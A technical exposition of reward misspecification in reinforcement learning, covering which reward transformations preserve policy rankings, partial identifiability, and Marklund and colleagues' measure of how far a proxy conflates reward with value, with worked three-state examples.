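Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if the first can be turned into the second by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number, in any order. The theorem applies to expected discounted return in environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can reach every state.

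It is easy to show that these changes preserve the ranking. Redistribution doesn't change any policy's score. Shaping subtracts the average potential of the starting states from every score, and this average is the same for all policies. Scaling multiplies every score by the same positive number. Together, these changes apply a positive affine transformation to the scores, which keeps them in the same order.

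The converse uses the fact that a policy's score is a sum of the expected rewards of state-action pairs, weighted by the policy's discounted visit counts. If a policy gives every action positive probability, any small enough change to its visit counts that the environment's constraints allow produces the visit counts of another policy. If two scores rank all such policies the same way, their surfaces of equal score must therefore be parallel, just as the lines of equal score had to be in the triangle of the three-state example. One score is then a positive affine transformation of the other, $J'_\pi = c\,J_\pi + k$.

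Scaling the first reward by $c$ and then shaping it with a potential of $-k$ at the starting states removes both constants. The two rewards now give every policy exactly the same score, and it remains to show that such rewards can differ only by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate do this by counting dimensions:

- With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the expected rewards form a list of $|S||A|$ numbers.
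- The visit counts span $|S|(|A|-1)+1$ dimensions, so there are $|S|-1$ independent ways to change the expected rewards without changing any policy's score.
- Potentials that average zero over the starting states also have $|S|-1$ free numbers, and shaping with them changes no policy's score.

Shaping therefore accounts for all the invisible changes to the expected rewards. Any remaining difference leaves the expected reward of every state-action pair unchanged, which is the definition of redistribution.

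The three-state example has six expected rewards, and the visit counts span four dimensions. For an agent that starts in the common state, two independent changes to the rewards therefore leave every policy's expected return the same. These changes come from the potentials of the instrumental goal and the terminal goal.

The theorem also explains why there was so little freedom to change the reward when it depended only on the state. In that case, the expected shaping term must be the same for "move" and "stay". In the common state, this means the common state and the instrumental goal must have equal potentials. At the instrumental goal, it means the instrumental and terminal goals must have equal potentials, so the potential must be constant.

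### Preserving only the best policies

Many more changes are harmless if only the optimal policies matter. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them. Choose any function $\psi$ of states to serve as the new value function. The new reward $R'$ has the same optimal policies as the old one if, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\right] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The optimal actions must reach the new value, and every other action must fall short of it, but the size of the shortfall doesn't matter.

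That freedom can badly distort the rest of the ranking. With $\psi = 0$, let a proxy for the three-state example give −100 for staying in the common state, −0.01 for staying at the instrumental goal and 0 for everything else. Cycling is still the best policy, with an average of 0, while staying at the instrumental goal averages −0.01 and staying in the common state averages −100. Staying at the instrumental goal, the worst policy under the true reward, is therefore second under the proxy, only 0.01 behind cycling. An agent that has learned to leave the common state has gained almost all the improvement this proxy offers, and if training stops there, it may stay at the instrumental goal.

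For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking. Knowing the optimal actions also leaves much about the reward undetermined. In each of the three states, either action or both can be optimal, which gives 27 patterns, while there are infinitely many possible rankings.

### A new environment or discount factor

A reward function may have to work somewhere other than where somebody designed or learned it. The harmless changes differ in how well they survive the move:

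| Change to the reward | New starting states | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Adding a constant (task never ends) | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Potential shaping | harmless | harmless | can change the ranking |
| Next-state redistribution | harmless | can change the ranking | harmless |

Whether redistribution preserves the ranking depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose "move" now succeeds only once in 40 attempts. Under the true reward, cycling still averages 19/42, or about 0.45 per step, and is the best policy. With the extra 14 for success and −1 for failure, each cycle gains 14 and loses 39, which lowers its total from 19 to −6, so the agent now does better to stay in the common state.

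Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, redistribution under the old ones can produce any expected reward under the new ones. If a learning method can't detect redistribution, the reward function it learns could therefore be arbitrarily wrong in the new environment, even when the probabilities have barely changed.

Small differences between environments require large rewards, however. If the chance of success falls from 1/15 to 1/16, raising the expected reward of "move" by 1 in the new environment but not in the old one requires rewards of −224 for success and +16 for failure. A learning method that favours small rewards seems unlikely to produce such numbers. Skalse and Abate also presume that similar environments would lead to similar rankings, but they leave the analysis to later work.

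Making the reward depend only on state and action rules out redistribution alone, but the problem remains. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer can still add the *expected* shaping term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]-\Phi(s)$. With average reward and a potential of 10 at the instrumental goal, this term gives the agent 10/15 for each attempt to move instead of 10 for each success. At 15 attempts per cycle, these rewards total 10, and the penalty for leaving cancels them. At 40 attempts, they total about 26.7, so the agent has a net gain of about 16.7 per cycle.

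Ordinary potential shaping is the safe choice for a designer who doesn't know how the environment behaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that if any transition might be possible, no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. But a designer usually knows something about the environment, for example that a robot can't jump across a building. Jenner and colleagues show that even then, shaping is often the only safe term. This holds if, whenever two different next states might follow a state, the agent might have separate actions leading to them.

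That result is about terms that are safe to add to every reward function. Two particular reward functions can rank policies the same way under all transition probabilities even when shaping and scaling can't turn one into the other. In an example from Skalse and Abate, one action in one state earns a reward of 1 or 0.5 depending on where it leads, and everything else gives zero. Swapping the two amounts never changes the ranking because, for any given transition probabilities, every policy's score is the same positive multiple of how often it takes that action, with later occasions discounted.

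Shaping terms no longer cancel when the discount factor is wrong. Suppose someone shapes the reward for $\gamma = 0.99$, with a potential of −1,000 at the instrumental goal, but the agent maximises average reward. The agent receives −990 on arrival, −1 − 990 + 1,000 = 9 for each step it stays, and 999 when it leaves. A full cycle earns −990 + 999 + 20 = 29. These rewards give the same averages as the plain bonus of 10 did, so staying at the instrumental goal becomes the best policy.

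Skalse and Abate prove that a general guarantee requires exactly the right discount factor, except when actions have no influence on the next state. They find this surprising, since people usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. It is also a problem when inferring a reward from behaviour, because it can be hard to tell what discount factor produced that behaviour.

### What behaviour and choices leave open

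If two reward functions lead to the same data, collecting more of that data cannot distinguish them. Researchers then call the reward function "partially identifiable". How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data and on the assumed link between a person's reward function and her behaviour.

An observer can learn very little about an agent's reward from perfect behaviour. An agent that always moves in the three-state example could have the true reward or the one with −100 and −0.01. If the observer also allows that the agent may be ignoring other equally good actions, even a reward of zero everywhere fits.

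Mistakes carry more information, provided they follow a known pattern. A common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{A(s,a)}$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the action's expected future reward minus that of the best action in the same state, measured in units of the noise in her choices. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one unit of noise, the advantage of staying is about −1.10 in the common state and −2.26 at the instrumental goal. She would therefore move 75% of the time in the common state and 91% of the time at the instrumental goal. These percentages rule out the strange reward, but shaping or redistribution would leave them unchanged. According to Skalse and colleagues, those are the only two changes that such behaviour can't reveal.

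Comparisons of complete runs leave a different set of reward changes undetected. A person who compares two runs sees what happened in each, so redistribution can affect her choices. For example, a run with an early success would look 14 points better. Shaping still doesn't affect her choices if all starting states have the same potential, and neither does any change to transitions the agent can't reach. Noise in her choices helps here too, because if she always picks the better run, her choices show only the order of the runs. That order may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

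All this assumes that the model of the person is correct. In the Boltzmann model, a wrong guess about the amount of noise only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error in the model is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. If only the optimal policies matter, the Boltzmann model tolerates any behaviour in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no errors.

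Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. In a fixed environment, shaping and redistribution don't affect the ranking of policies, so data that leave only these two undetermined are good enough for training an agent there. Perfect demonstrations that show every optimal action in every state are enough to find an optimal policy, but they don't determine how the suboptimal policies rank. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proposes measuring ambiguity as the largest distance between two reward functions that fit the same data, so the result depends on the distance measure used.

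If Alice's assistant only ever has to choose between the same two dishes, it can serve her well without knowing why she took the vegetables. Her reason matters once a healthier ice cream is available.

Data from several environments, or of different kinds, can narrow the possibilities. If someone could report the expected return of each action in each state, those numbers would reveal shaping but not redistribution. Adding scores for complete runs would narrow the possibilities further, because they reveal redistribution, though they miss shaping whose potential is zero at the start. In the three-state example, observing Boltzmann-rational behaviour both when "move" succeeds once in 15 attempts and when it succeeds once in 40 would rule out the redistribution with 14 and −1, because its expected value is zero only at the first success rate.

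## Splitting a proxy into true reward and value

Mixing value into reward is not one of the harmless changes. In general no combination of rescaling, shaping and redistribution produces it, so it can change which policy ranks highest. Marklund and colleagues measure the amount of mixing with a weighted average. In their definition, a proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if there are numbers $c$, $k$ and $\beta$, with $c$ above 0 and $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1, such that in every state

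$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s).$$

The weight $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 0.2$ the proxy is four parts true reward to one part value, and at $\beta = 1$ it is value alone. The definition leaves out $\beta = 0$ because such a proxy contains no value and ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

The numbers $c$ and $k$ adjust the proxy's unit and zero point before the comparison. Neither affects the ranking of policies, so neither should affect $\beta$. Van Roy's version multiplies $k$ by a vector of ones to make clear that every state gets the same constant. A negative $c$ would reverse the ranking, so the definition excludes it.

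In the three-state example, a proxy with $\beta = 0.2$ looks like this:

| State | True reward | Value | 80% reward, 20% value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.765 | 2.553 | 32.53 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.882 | 19.776 | 204.76 |

The last column is the fourth column times 10, plus 7. Setting $c = 0.1$ and $k = -0.7$ reverses this. Someone who saw only the proxy would notice nothing odd, except perhaps that the instrumental goal, which has the lowest true reward, ranks second.

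Changing the units of the true reward doesn't affect $\beta$ either. If every true reward doubles, every value doubles too, so the proportions of the mix stay the same. If every true reward rises by 5, so does the best average, which means value stays the same and $k$ changes to offset the increase.

### When reward and value coincide

The definition requires that $V_*$ not be a positive affine transformation of $r$. Otherwise, every weighted average of the two would rank policies exactly as $r$ does, and $\beta$ would be meaningless because a proxy that fit with one value of $\beta$ would fit with all of them.

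This happens when future states don't depend on the present one. For example, a machine might sort parcels that arrive in random order, with a reward that depends on the parcel in front of it. The next parcel doesn't depend on the current one, so the expected value of the next state is the same in every state, and value equals reward plus a constant.

It also happens in every environment with only two states, provided their rewards differ. On two states, any non-constant function is an affine change of any other, so it is enough to show that reward and value put the states in the same order, as the proof below does. An example of harmful conflation therefore needs at least three states, the number in Marklund and colleagues' example.

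### Why there is only one answer

$\beta$ can measure something only if a proxy can't have two different values of it. Marklund and colleagues prove that the value is unique by showing that $r$, $V_*$ and the constant function are linearly independent, meaning that none of the three is a linear combination of the other two.

Neither $r$ nor $V_*$ can be constant. If $r$ were constant, every state would have the average reward, so $V_*$ would be constant too and the precondition would fail. If $V_*$ were constant, the value equation $V_* = r - r_* + PV_*$ would reduce to $r = r_*$, making $r$ constant, which the first case rules out.

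The only remaining way for independence to fail is that $V_* = m\,r + d$ for some $m$ other than zero. The precondition rules out a positive $m$. For a negative one, write $m = -n$ and put it into the value equation. The constant $d$ cancels, leaving

$$(1+n)\,r(s) = r_* + n\,\mathbb{E}[r(S')],$$

where $S'$ is the next state under the optimal policy. Marklund and colleagues finish with an argument about eigenvalues, but it is enough to look at the extremes. In the state with the highest reward, the expected next reward can't be higher than the present one, so the equation makes the highest reward at most $r_*$. In the state with the lowest reward, the same reasoning makes the lowest reward at least $r_*$. All rewards would then equal $r_*$, which contradicts the fact that $r$ isn't constant. Value can't be the mirror image of reward in any environment.

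Independence means that there is only one way to write the proxy as

$$\hat r = a\,r + b\,V_* + d.$$

Dividing the definition by $c$ gives $a = (1-\beta)/c$ and $b = \beta/c$. The two weights in the definition sum to one, so $a + b = 1/c$. That determines $c$, and with it the degree:

$$\beta = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The proxy in the table is $8r + 2V_* + 7$, so $\beta = 2/10$. The weights must sum to one because otherwise $c$ and both weights could double together, and the answer would not be unique.

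### Computing the degree from differences

One can find $\beta$ without first solving for $c$ and $k$. Subtracting the definition for one state from the definition for another removes $k$, and dividing one such difference by another removes $c$.

With the common state as the reference point, the proxy differences are $32.53 - 7 = 25.53$ and $204.76 - 7 = 197.76$. Their ratio is about 0.129. The weighted average must show the same ratio:

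$$\frac{-(1-\beta) + 16.765\,\beta}{20\,(1-\beta) + 18.882\,\beta} = \frac{25.53}{197.76}.$$

The numerator simplifies to $-1 + 17.765\beta$ and the denominator to $20 - 1.118\beta$. Writing $q$ for the ratio on the right,

$$\beta = \frac{1 + 20q}{17.765 + 1.118q} = \frac{3.582}{17.909} = 0.20.$$

The sign of $c$ also has to be checked, because a proxy with all signs flipped, $(-7, -32.53, -204.76)$, has the same ratio and gives the same 0.20. Dividing $20 - 1.118 \times 0.20 = 19.776$ by the original proxy's difference of 197.76 gives $c = 0.1$. The flipped proxy's difference is $-197.76$, which gives $c = -0.1$, so it doesn't qualify.

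The same formula applied to other proxies for this environment shows what the definition catches:

| Proxy | Ratio of differences | Solution for $\beta$ | Conflates reward and value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −25, 20) | −1.25 | −1.47 | No |
| (0, −1, 20) | −0.05 | 0 | No, this is the true reward |
| (0, 1, 20) | 0.05 | 0.11 | Yes |
| (7, 32.53, 204.76) | 0.129 | 0.20 | Yes |
| (0, 9, 20) | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
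| (0, 18, 20) | 0.90 | 1.01 | No |

Marklund and colleagues discuss a proxy that is right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives $M/20$. With $M = 20$, that proxy is $(0, 1, 20)$. The proxy $(0, 9, 20)$ gives a bonus of 10 for reaching the instrumental goal. Both proxies have a degree of conflation, even though someone could write down either one without computing a value function. So $\beta$ describes the numbers in a proxy but doesn't show how they were chosen.

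It also describes only one kind of error. The proxy $(0, -25, 20)$ is seriously misspecified because its cost is in the wrong unit. But it exaggerates the cost of the means, so no $\beta$ in the permitted range fits it.

### Shaping without the subtraction

The value equation shows what conflation adds to the true reward. Replacing $V_*$ in the definition with $r - r_* + PV_*$ gives

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_* = r + \beta\,PV_* - \beta\,r_*.$$

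The last term is a constant, so up to scale and a constant, a conflated proxy is the full true reward plus $\beta$ times the expected value of the next state under the optimal policy. Conflation adds this value term without diluting the true reward.

In the example at $\beta = 0.2$, the addition is 0.224 in the common state, 3.776 at the instrumental goal and zero at the terminal goal. It is largest at the instrumental goal because the optimal policy leads from there to the state with the highest value. It is zero at the terminal goal because the next state is the common state, which has value zero.

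This closely resembles potential shaping with $\beta V_*$ as the potential, but it lacks the subtraction that makes shaping rewards cancel. A conflated proxy also rewards the agent for the next state that the *optimal* policy would reach, even if the agent does something else. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal receives 3.776 on every step, as if it were about to move on.

| Policy | Extra reward per step, conflation | Extra reward per step, shaping |
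|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.42 | 0 |
| Stay in the common state | 0.22 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 3.78 | 0 |

Adding the same extra reward to every policy's score would not change their ranking, but here the worst policy gets nine times as much extra as the best. In general, a policy's score under the mixed reward is $1-\beta$ times its average true reward plus $\beta$ times the average value of the states where it spends its time.

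Adding value works very well once the subtraction is restored. With average reward and $V_*$ itself as the potential, the best action in every state earns exactly $r_*$, or 1.118 in the example, and any other action earns $r_*$ plus its (negative) advantage. Moving on from the instrumental goal earns $-1 + 18.882 - 16.765 = 1.118$, and staying earns −1, so an agent could act well by looking at a single step. Marklund and colleagues point out the same contrast in earlier work, which found that using the advantage function as the proxy preserves the optimal policies, while using the value function can produce the worst policy.

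*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to added terms that don't come from a potential. It also gave methods for building potentials from subgoals.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms that learn the value of each action, shaping has the same effect on every update as using the potential as the learner's initial estimate of value. Experience can correct an initial estimate, but it can't correct value that a conflated proxy includes without the subtraction, because that value is part of the objective.

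There is one setting in which adding value without subtracting it gives the right answer. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a guess $h$ at the value function and change both the reward and the discount factor:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(S')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma,$$

where the mixing coefficient $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the true optimal value function, this introduces no bias. The reason is simple. The optimal value of a state is the best available sum of present reward and $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. The new reward hands over a share $1-\lambda$ of that future value in advance, and the lower discount factor lets the agent count only the remaining share $\lambda$ for itself. Each bit of future reward counts once.

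A conflated proxy rewards the agent in advance for a share of the future without shortening its horizon, so part of the future counts twice. Suppose $\lambda = 0.8$, $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and the agent receives 0.2 times the value of whatever state its own action leads to. With a discount factor of 0.8, moving on from the instrumental goal and then cycling is worth 22.35, while staying there forever is worth 11.76. If the agent maximises average reward instead, staying earns 2.35 per step and cycling only 1.54. The rewards are identical in both cases, and only the horizon differs. The missing subtraction is therefore enough to make staying the better policy, even without the second fault of rewarding a move the agent doesn't make.

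Cheng and colleagues raise $\lambda$ towards 1 during training, which removes the added value by the end and limits the harm from a bad guess. In simulated robot tasks, their method generally learned faster than the same algorithm with the plain reward. Potential shaping did worse than the plain reward, even though it preserves the ranking of policies. They attribute this to shaping changing the scale of rewards and leaving the horizon long.

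### Most proxies have no degree

For three states, Marklund and colleagues draw reward functions as arrows in the plane of the triangle of state frequencies, ignoring scale and added constants. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, the arrows for true reward and value are about 57 degrees apart. Every direction between them is a conflated proxy, so about 16% of all directions fit the definition.

This changes if we add a fourth state, a side room with reward 0 that the agent can enter from the instrumental goal and that always leads back to it. The best policy is still the cycle, and the side room's value is the value of the instrumental goal minus one average reward, $16.765 - 1.118 = 15.647$. A proxy that gives the original three states rewards of 7, 32.53 and 204.76 can then be split only if it gives the side room 38.29.

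There is no reason to expect the side room's proxy reward to be 38.29. A designer might give a bonus at the instrumental goal and leave the side room at 7, level with the common state. Then $\beta$ is 0.20 at the instrumental goal and 0 at the side room, so no single $\beta$ fits the whole proxy and its degree is undefined. The arrows for four states point into three-dimensional space, but those between $r$ and $V_*$ lie in a flat fan with no volume, so a proxy picked at random has zero probability of lying in that fan.

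Marklund and colleagues call their definition "likely to be too restrictive" for real settings, and the caveat remains in the 2026 AAAI proceedings version. They expect that in practice, anticipation of future reward strongly influences a learned reward without producing an exact weighted average. They also say that weaker conditions are enough to cause the problem in their example, but they don't formulate one. The definition provides a simplified case for proving theorems, and I don't think anyone should expect to measure an exact $\beta$ in a deployed system.

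### The same proxy in another environment

Value depends on the environment, so a proxy can have one degree of conflation in one place and a different degree in another. Here the proxy $(7, 32.53, 204.76)$ and the true reward stay fixed, and only the chance that "move" succeeds in the common state changes:

| Chance of success | Value of instrumental goal | Value of terminal goal | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
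| 1/40 | 18.095 | 19.548 | 0.19 |
| 1/15 | 16.765 | 18.882 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 9.500 | 15.250 | 0.32 |

The degree is highest in the last row, where the proxy does no harm. A cycle there takes only four steps and earns 62.8 of proxy reward per step, compared with 32.53 for staying at the instrumental goal. A higher $\beta$ therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse outcome, and you can learn little about which proxy is more dangerous by comparing degrees across environments.

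An exact fit can also disappear when the environment changes. With the side room at 38.29, the four-state proxy has a degree of exactly 0.20 when "move" succeeds once in 15 attempts. When "move" succeeds once in 40 attempts, the instrumental goal gives a $\beta$ of 0.187 and the side room gives 0.179, so no single $\beta$ fits both. The proxy still contains the old environment's value function.

Even the choice of time step affects $\beta$, because reward is an amount per step and value is a total. Suppose someone describes the same environment in half-steps, each with half the reward. The value at the start of each old step stays the same. The proxy $8r + 2V_* + 7$ is then 16 times the new reward plus 2 times value plus 7, so $\beta$ falls from 0.20 to $2/18 \approx 0.11$.

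### People can be wrong about value

The definition uses $V_*$, the correct value under the optimal policy. If value enters a proxy through a person's judgement, the proxy contains her estimate of value rather than $V_*$. Marklund and Van Roy use reward to represent her goals and a separate value function, which may be wrong, to represent her beliefs about what comes next.

In one example, a robot moves on a five-by-five grid. Two people both want it to reach the top right corner and stay there. They agree that each step has a 90% chance of bringing the robot closer and otherwise leaves it in place. One knows that walls stop the robot, but the other believes that it can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side.

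A person who knows about the walls counts eight moves to the goal from the bottom left corner and four from the centre. With one unit of reward per step at the goal, the corner has a value of about −8.9 relative to the goal, and the centre −4.4. The person with the mistaken belief thinks the corner is two moves away, which gives it a value of −2.2, well above the centre. A proxy that mixes in her estimates will reward the robot for sitting in the corner, which is as far from the goal as it can get. This is a case of confusing means with ends, but no $\beta$ fits it. The true reward is zero in both cells and the correct value is lower in the corner, so any mix of the two that includes some value ranks the corner below the centre.

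Estimates that get every difference in value wrong by the same factor cause a milder problem. If someone overestimates these differences by a factor of two and gives her estimates a weight of 0.2, the proxy is $0.8r + 0.4V_*$, and its degree is 0.33.

Allowing any value function a person could hold would not repair the definition. For any proxy and any $\beta$ above zero, subtracting $(1-\beta)r$ from the proxy and dividing by $\beta$ gives a "value function" that makes the equation true, so every proxy would have every positive degree. A definition based on human beliefs therefore needs separate evidence of what those beliefs are.

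### A looser measure

A natural alternative is to ask for the best fit instead of an exact one. The following is an illustration, not an established measure. Choose $a$, $b$ and $d$ to minimise

$$\sum_s w(s)\,\big[\hat r(s) - a\,r(s) - b\,V_*(s) - d\,\big]^2,$$

where the weights $w(s)$ express how much each state matters. If $a$ is at least zero and $b$ is above zero, $b/(a+b)$ serves as an approximate degree. The residual, the share of the proxy's variation that the fit leaves unexplained, shows how seriously to take it. When the proxy fits exactly, the residual is zero and the result is the $\beta$ of Marklund and colleagues.

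Jenner and colleagues similarly split any reward into two parts, a representative and a potential shaping term. They use a condition from vector calculus to pick one representative from each family of rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Unlike the residual here, which can be anything, the shaping term cannot change the ranking of policies.

For the four-state proxy with a 7 in the side room and equal weights on all states, the approximate degree is 0.12 and the residual is 2.0%. The residual is small because most of the variation comes from the large reward at the terminal goal, which the fit matches easily. But the fit gives 17.1 at the instrumental goal, where the proxy has 32.5, and 24.5 in the side room, where the proxy has 7. An agent optimising the fitted rewards would move back and forth between the side room and the instrumental goal, while an agent optimising the actual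 proxy would stay at the instrumental goal.

The fit also depends on the weights. If they follow the visits of the cycling policy, the side room gets a weight of zero, and the fit becomes exact with a degree of 0.20. Computing the fit requires knowing the true reward and the correct value function, which limits it to test environments where both are known.

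## How little conflation reverses the best policy

With a degree of conflation of 0.20, the best policy under the proxy in the three-state example is to stay at the instrumental goal, although this earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that far smaller degrees can produce the same result if the environment is extreme enough. In their Theorem 1, the proxy's degree of conflation is at least some fixed minimum above zero, however small, for every choice of $M$, the reward at the terminal goal, and $\epsilon$, the chance that "move" gets the agent out of the common state. Then, once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that is optimal under the proxy has a true average reward of −1.

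The minimum degree of conflation is fixed first, and how extreme $M$ and $\epsilon$ must be depends on it. If $M$ and $\epsilon$ are fixed first instead, a small enough degree leaves the best policy unchanged. The claim in the theorem's name, "slight conflation induces severe misalignment", is therefore true of a family of environments but can be false of any one of them.

### The proof

For any reward function, at least one of the three patterns of behaviour is optimal, so it is enough to compare their scores under the proxy. Write $\hat r_c$, $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_t$ for the proxy rewards at the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal beats staying in the common state if

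$$\hat r_i > \hat r_c.$$

It beats cycling if $\hat r_i$ is above the cycling policy's average, $(\hat r_c + \epsilon\hat r_i + \epsilon\hat r_t)/(1+2\epsilon)$, which simplifies to

$$(1+\epsilon)\,\hat r_i > \hat r_c + \epsilon\,\hat r_t.$$

If both conditions hold, every optimal policy under the proxy ends up at the instrumental goal for good and earns −1.

The condition for beating cycling implies the other one. The terminal goal has both a higher reward and a higher value than the common state, so any weighted average of reward and value is also higher for the terminal goal, and $\hat r_t > \hat r_c$. Replacing $\hat r_t$ with $\hat r_c$ on the right-hand side of the first condition therefore makes that side smaller, so $(1+\epsilon)\hat r_i > (1+\epsilon)\hat r_c$.

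The next step is to substitute the values. With the common state at zero, the value equation gives the instrumental goal a value of $(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$ and the terminal goal a value of $M - r_*$. A proxy of degree $\beta$, with its scale and constant removed, then has $\hat r_c = 0$ and

$$\hat r_i = -1 + \beta\,\frac{M+2\epsilon}{1+2\epsilon}, \qquad \hat r_t = M - \beta\,\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

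Marklund and colleagues assume that $\epsilon$ is below $\beta/3$, where $\beta$ now stands for the minimum degree, and show that the left side of the cycling condition then exceeds the right side by more than $\tfrac{2}{9}\beta^2 M - 2$. This is positive when $M$ is above $9/\beta^2$, which completes the proof. They don't solve for the exact degree at which the best policy changes.

These bounds are generous. They require $\epsilon$ below 1/15 and $M$ above 225 for a degree of 0.2, and $\epsilon$ below 1/300 and $M$ above 90,000 for a degree of 0.01.

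### The exact threshold

Solving the cycling condition for $\beta$ gives the exact threshold. For $M=20$ and $\epsilon=1/15$, staying at the instrumental goal scores $-1+17.765\beta$ under the proxy, and cycling scores $1.118+0.979\beta$. Staying in the common state always scores 0.

| $\beta$ | Proxy score, staying at instrumental goal | Proxy score, cycling | True average reward of the proxy's best policy |
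|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.118 | 1.118 |
| 0.05 | −0.112 | 1.167 | 1.118 |
| 0.10 | 0.776 | 1.216 | 1.118 |
| 0.15 | 1.665 | 1.265 | −1 |
| 0.20 | 2.553 | 1.313 | −1 |

The two proxy scores are equal at $\beta = 2.118/16.786 \approx 0.126$. Both change smoothly as $\beta$ rises past this value, but the true reward of the policy with the higher proxy score drops from its maximum to its minimum. At $\beta=0.13$, staying scores only 0.06 more per step, so an imperfectly trained agent could end up with either policy, even though their true rewards differ by 2.118 per step.

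Two lower-ranked policies swap places before the best policy changes. From $\beta\approx0.056$, the proxy ranks staying at the instrumental goal above staying in the common state, while cycling is still best.

For any $M$ and $\epsilon$, the best policy flips when

$$\beta > \frac{(1+2\epsilon)(1+\epsilon+\epsilon M)}{M(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)+\epsilon(2+\epsilon)}.$$

For large $M$ and small $\epsilon$, the right side is close to $\epsilon + 1/M$, and a rough argument shows why. The value of the instrumental goal is close to $M$, so staying there scores about $-1+\beta M$. An agent that cycles collects $M$ about once every $1/\epsilon$ steps, so it scores about $\epsilon M$. Setting the two scores equal and dividing by $M$ gives $\beta = \epsilon + 1/M$.

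| $M$ | $\epsilon$ | Exact threshold | $\epsilon + 1/M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.606 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 1/15 | 0.428 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 1/5 | 0.288 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 1/15 | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The threshold approaches zero only if both numbers become extreme. With $\epsilon=1/15$, it stays at or above 0.071 however large the reward at the terminal goal is. With $M=20$, it stays at or above 0.05 however long the wait is.

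The formula also shows how loose the proof's bound is. At $\epsilon=1/15$ and a degree of 0.2, the flip happens once $M$ exceeds about 8.5, while the published bound is 225. Pure value, with $\beta=1$, almost always fails. The trip to the terminal goal is worth making only if $M$ is above 1, and Marklund and colleagues show that pure value fails when $M > (1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, which is about 1.08 at $\epsilon=1/15$.

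When the proxy's only error is a reward of $M/20$ at the instrumental goal, the cycling condition becomes $(1+\epsilon)/20 > \epsilon$, so the agent stays put only if $\epsilon$ is below 1/19, whatever the value of $M$. At $\epsilon=1/15$ the agent would still cycle, because cycling has a proxy score of 1.235, compared with 1 for staying.

A degree of conflation therefore has to be compared with the threshold for the same environment. The proxy $(7, 32.53, 204.76)$ has its highest degree when "move" succeeds half the time, but it is harmless there because that degree is still below the threshold of 0.634. When the success probability is 1/15 or 1/40, the proxy's degree is well above the threshold, which is only 0.126 or 0.078 respectively.

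### Why a slight tilt is enough

The theorem has a simple geometric explanation. The triangle of attainable frequencies sits inside a larger equilateral triangle. Each corner of the larger triangle represents spending all one's time in one state, with the terminal goal at the top. The two triangles share a base, but the top corner of the attainable triangle, which represents the cycling policy, is only 1/17 as high as the top of the larger one.

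The best policy under a reward function is the attainable point farthest in the direction of its arrow. Because the triangle is so flat, a small turn of the arrow can change which policy is best. The arrow for the true reward points 2.4 degrees left of vertical. The long upper edge runs from the cycling policy down to the policy that stays at the instrumental goal, and the line perpendicular to this edge points 3.2 degrees right of vertical. Cycling is best for arrows between these two directions, and staying is best when the arrow leans further right than the perpendicular. Turning the true reward's arrow right by just over 5.6 degrees, about a tenth of the angle between true reward and value, therefore reverses the best policy.

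The two terms in $\epsilon + 1/M$ correspond to these two small angles. A larger $M$ brings the reward arrow closer to vertical from the left, and a smaller $\epsilon$ flattens the triangle, which brings the perpendicular closer to vertical from the right. With $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the turn needed is about one degree. In a 2025 talk, Marklund and colleagues drew this picture for the first four combinations in the table above. Their drawings also show the arrow for value leaning further towards the instrumental goal as $M$ rises or $\epsilon$ falls.

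In larger environments the attainable frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces in many dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shape to explain why optimising a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An agent that moves in the direction that improves the proxy fastest may also raise the true reward, until it reaches a face of the polytope and has to slide along it. Whether the true reward still rises there depends on the angles the proxy makes with the face's perpendicular and with the true reward.

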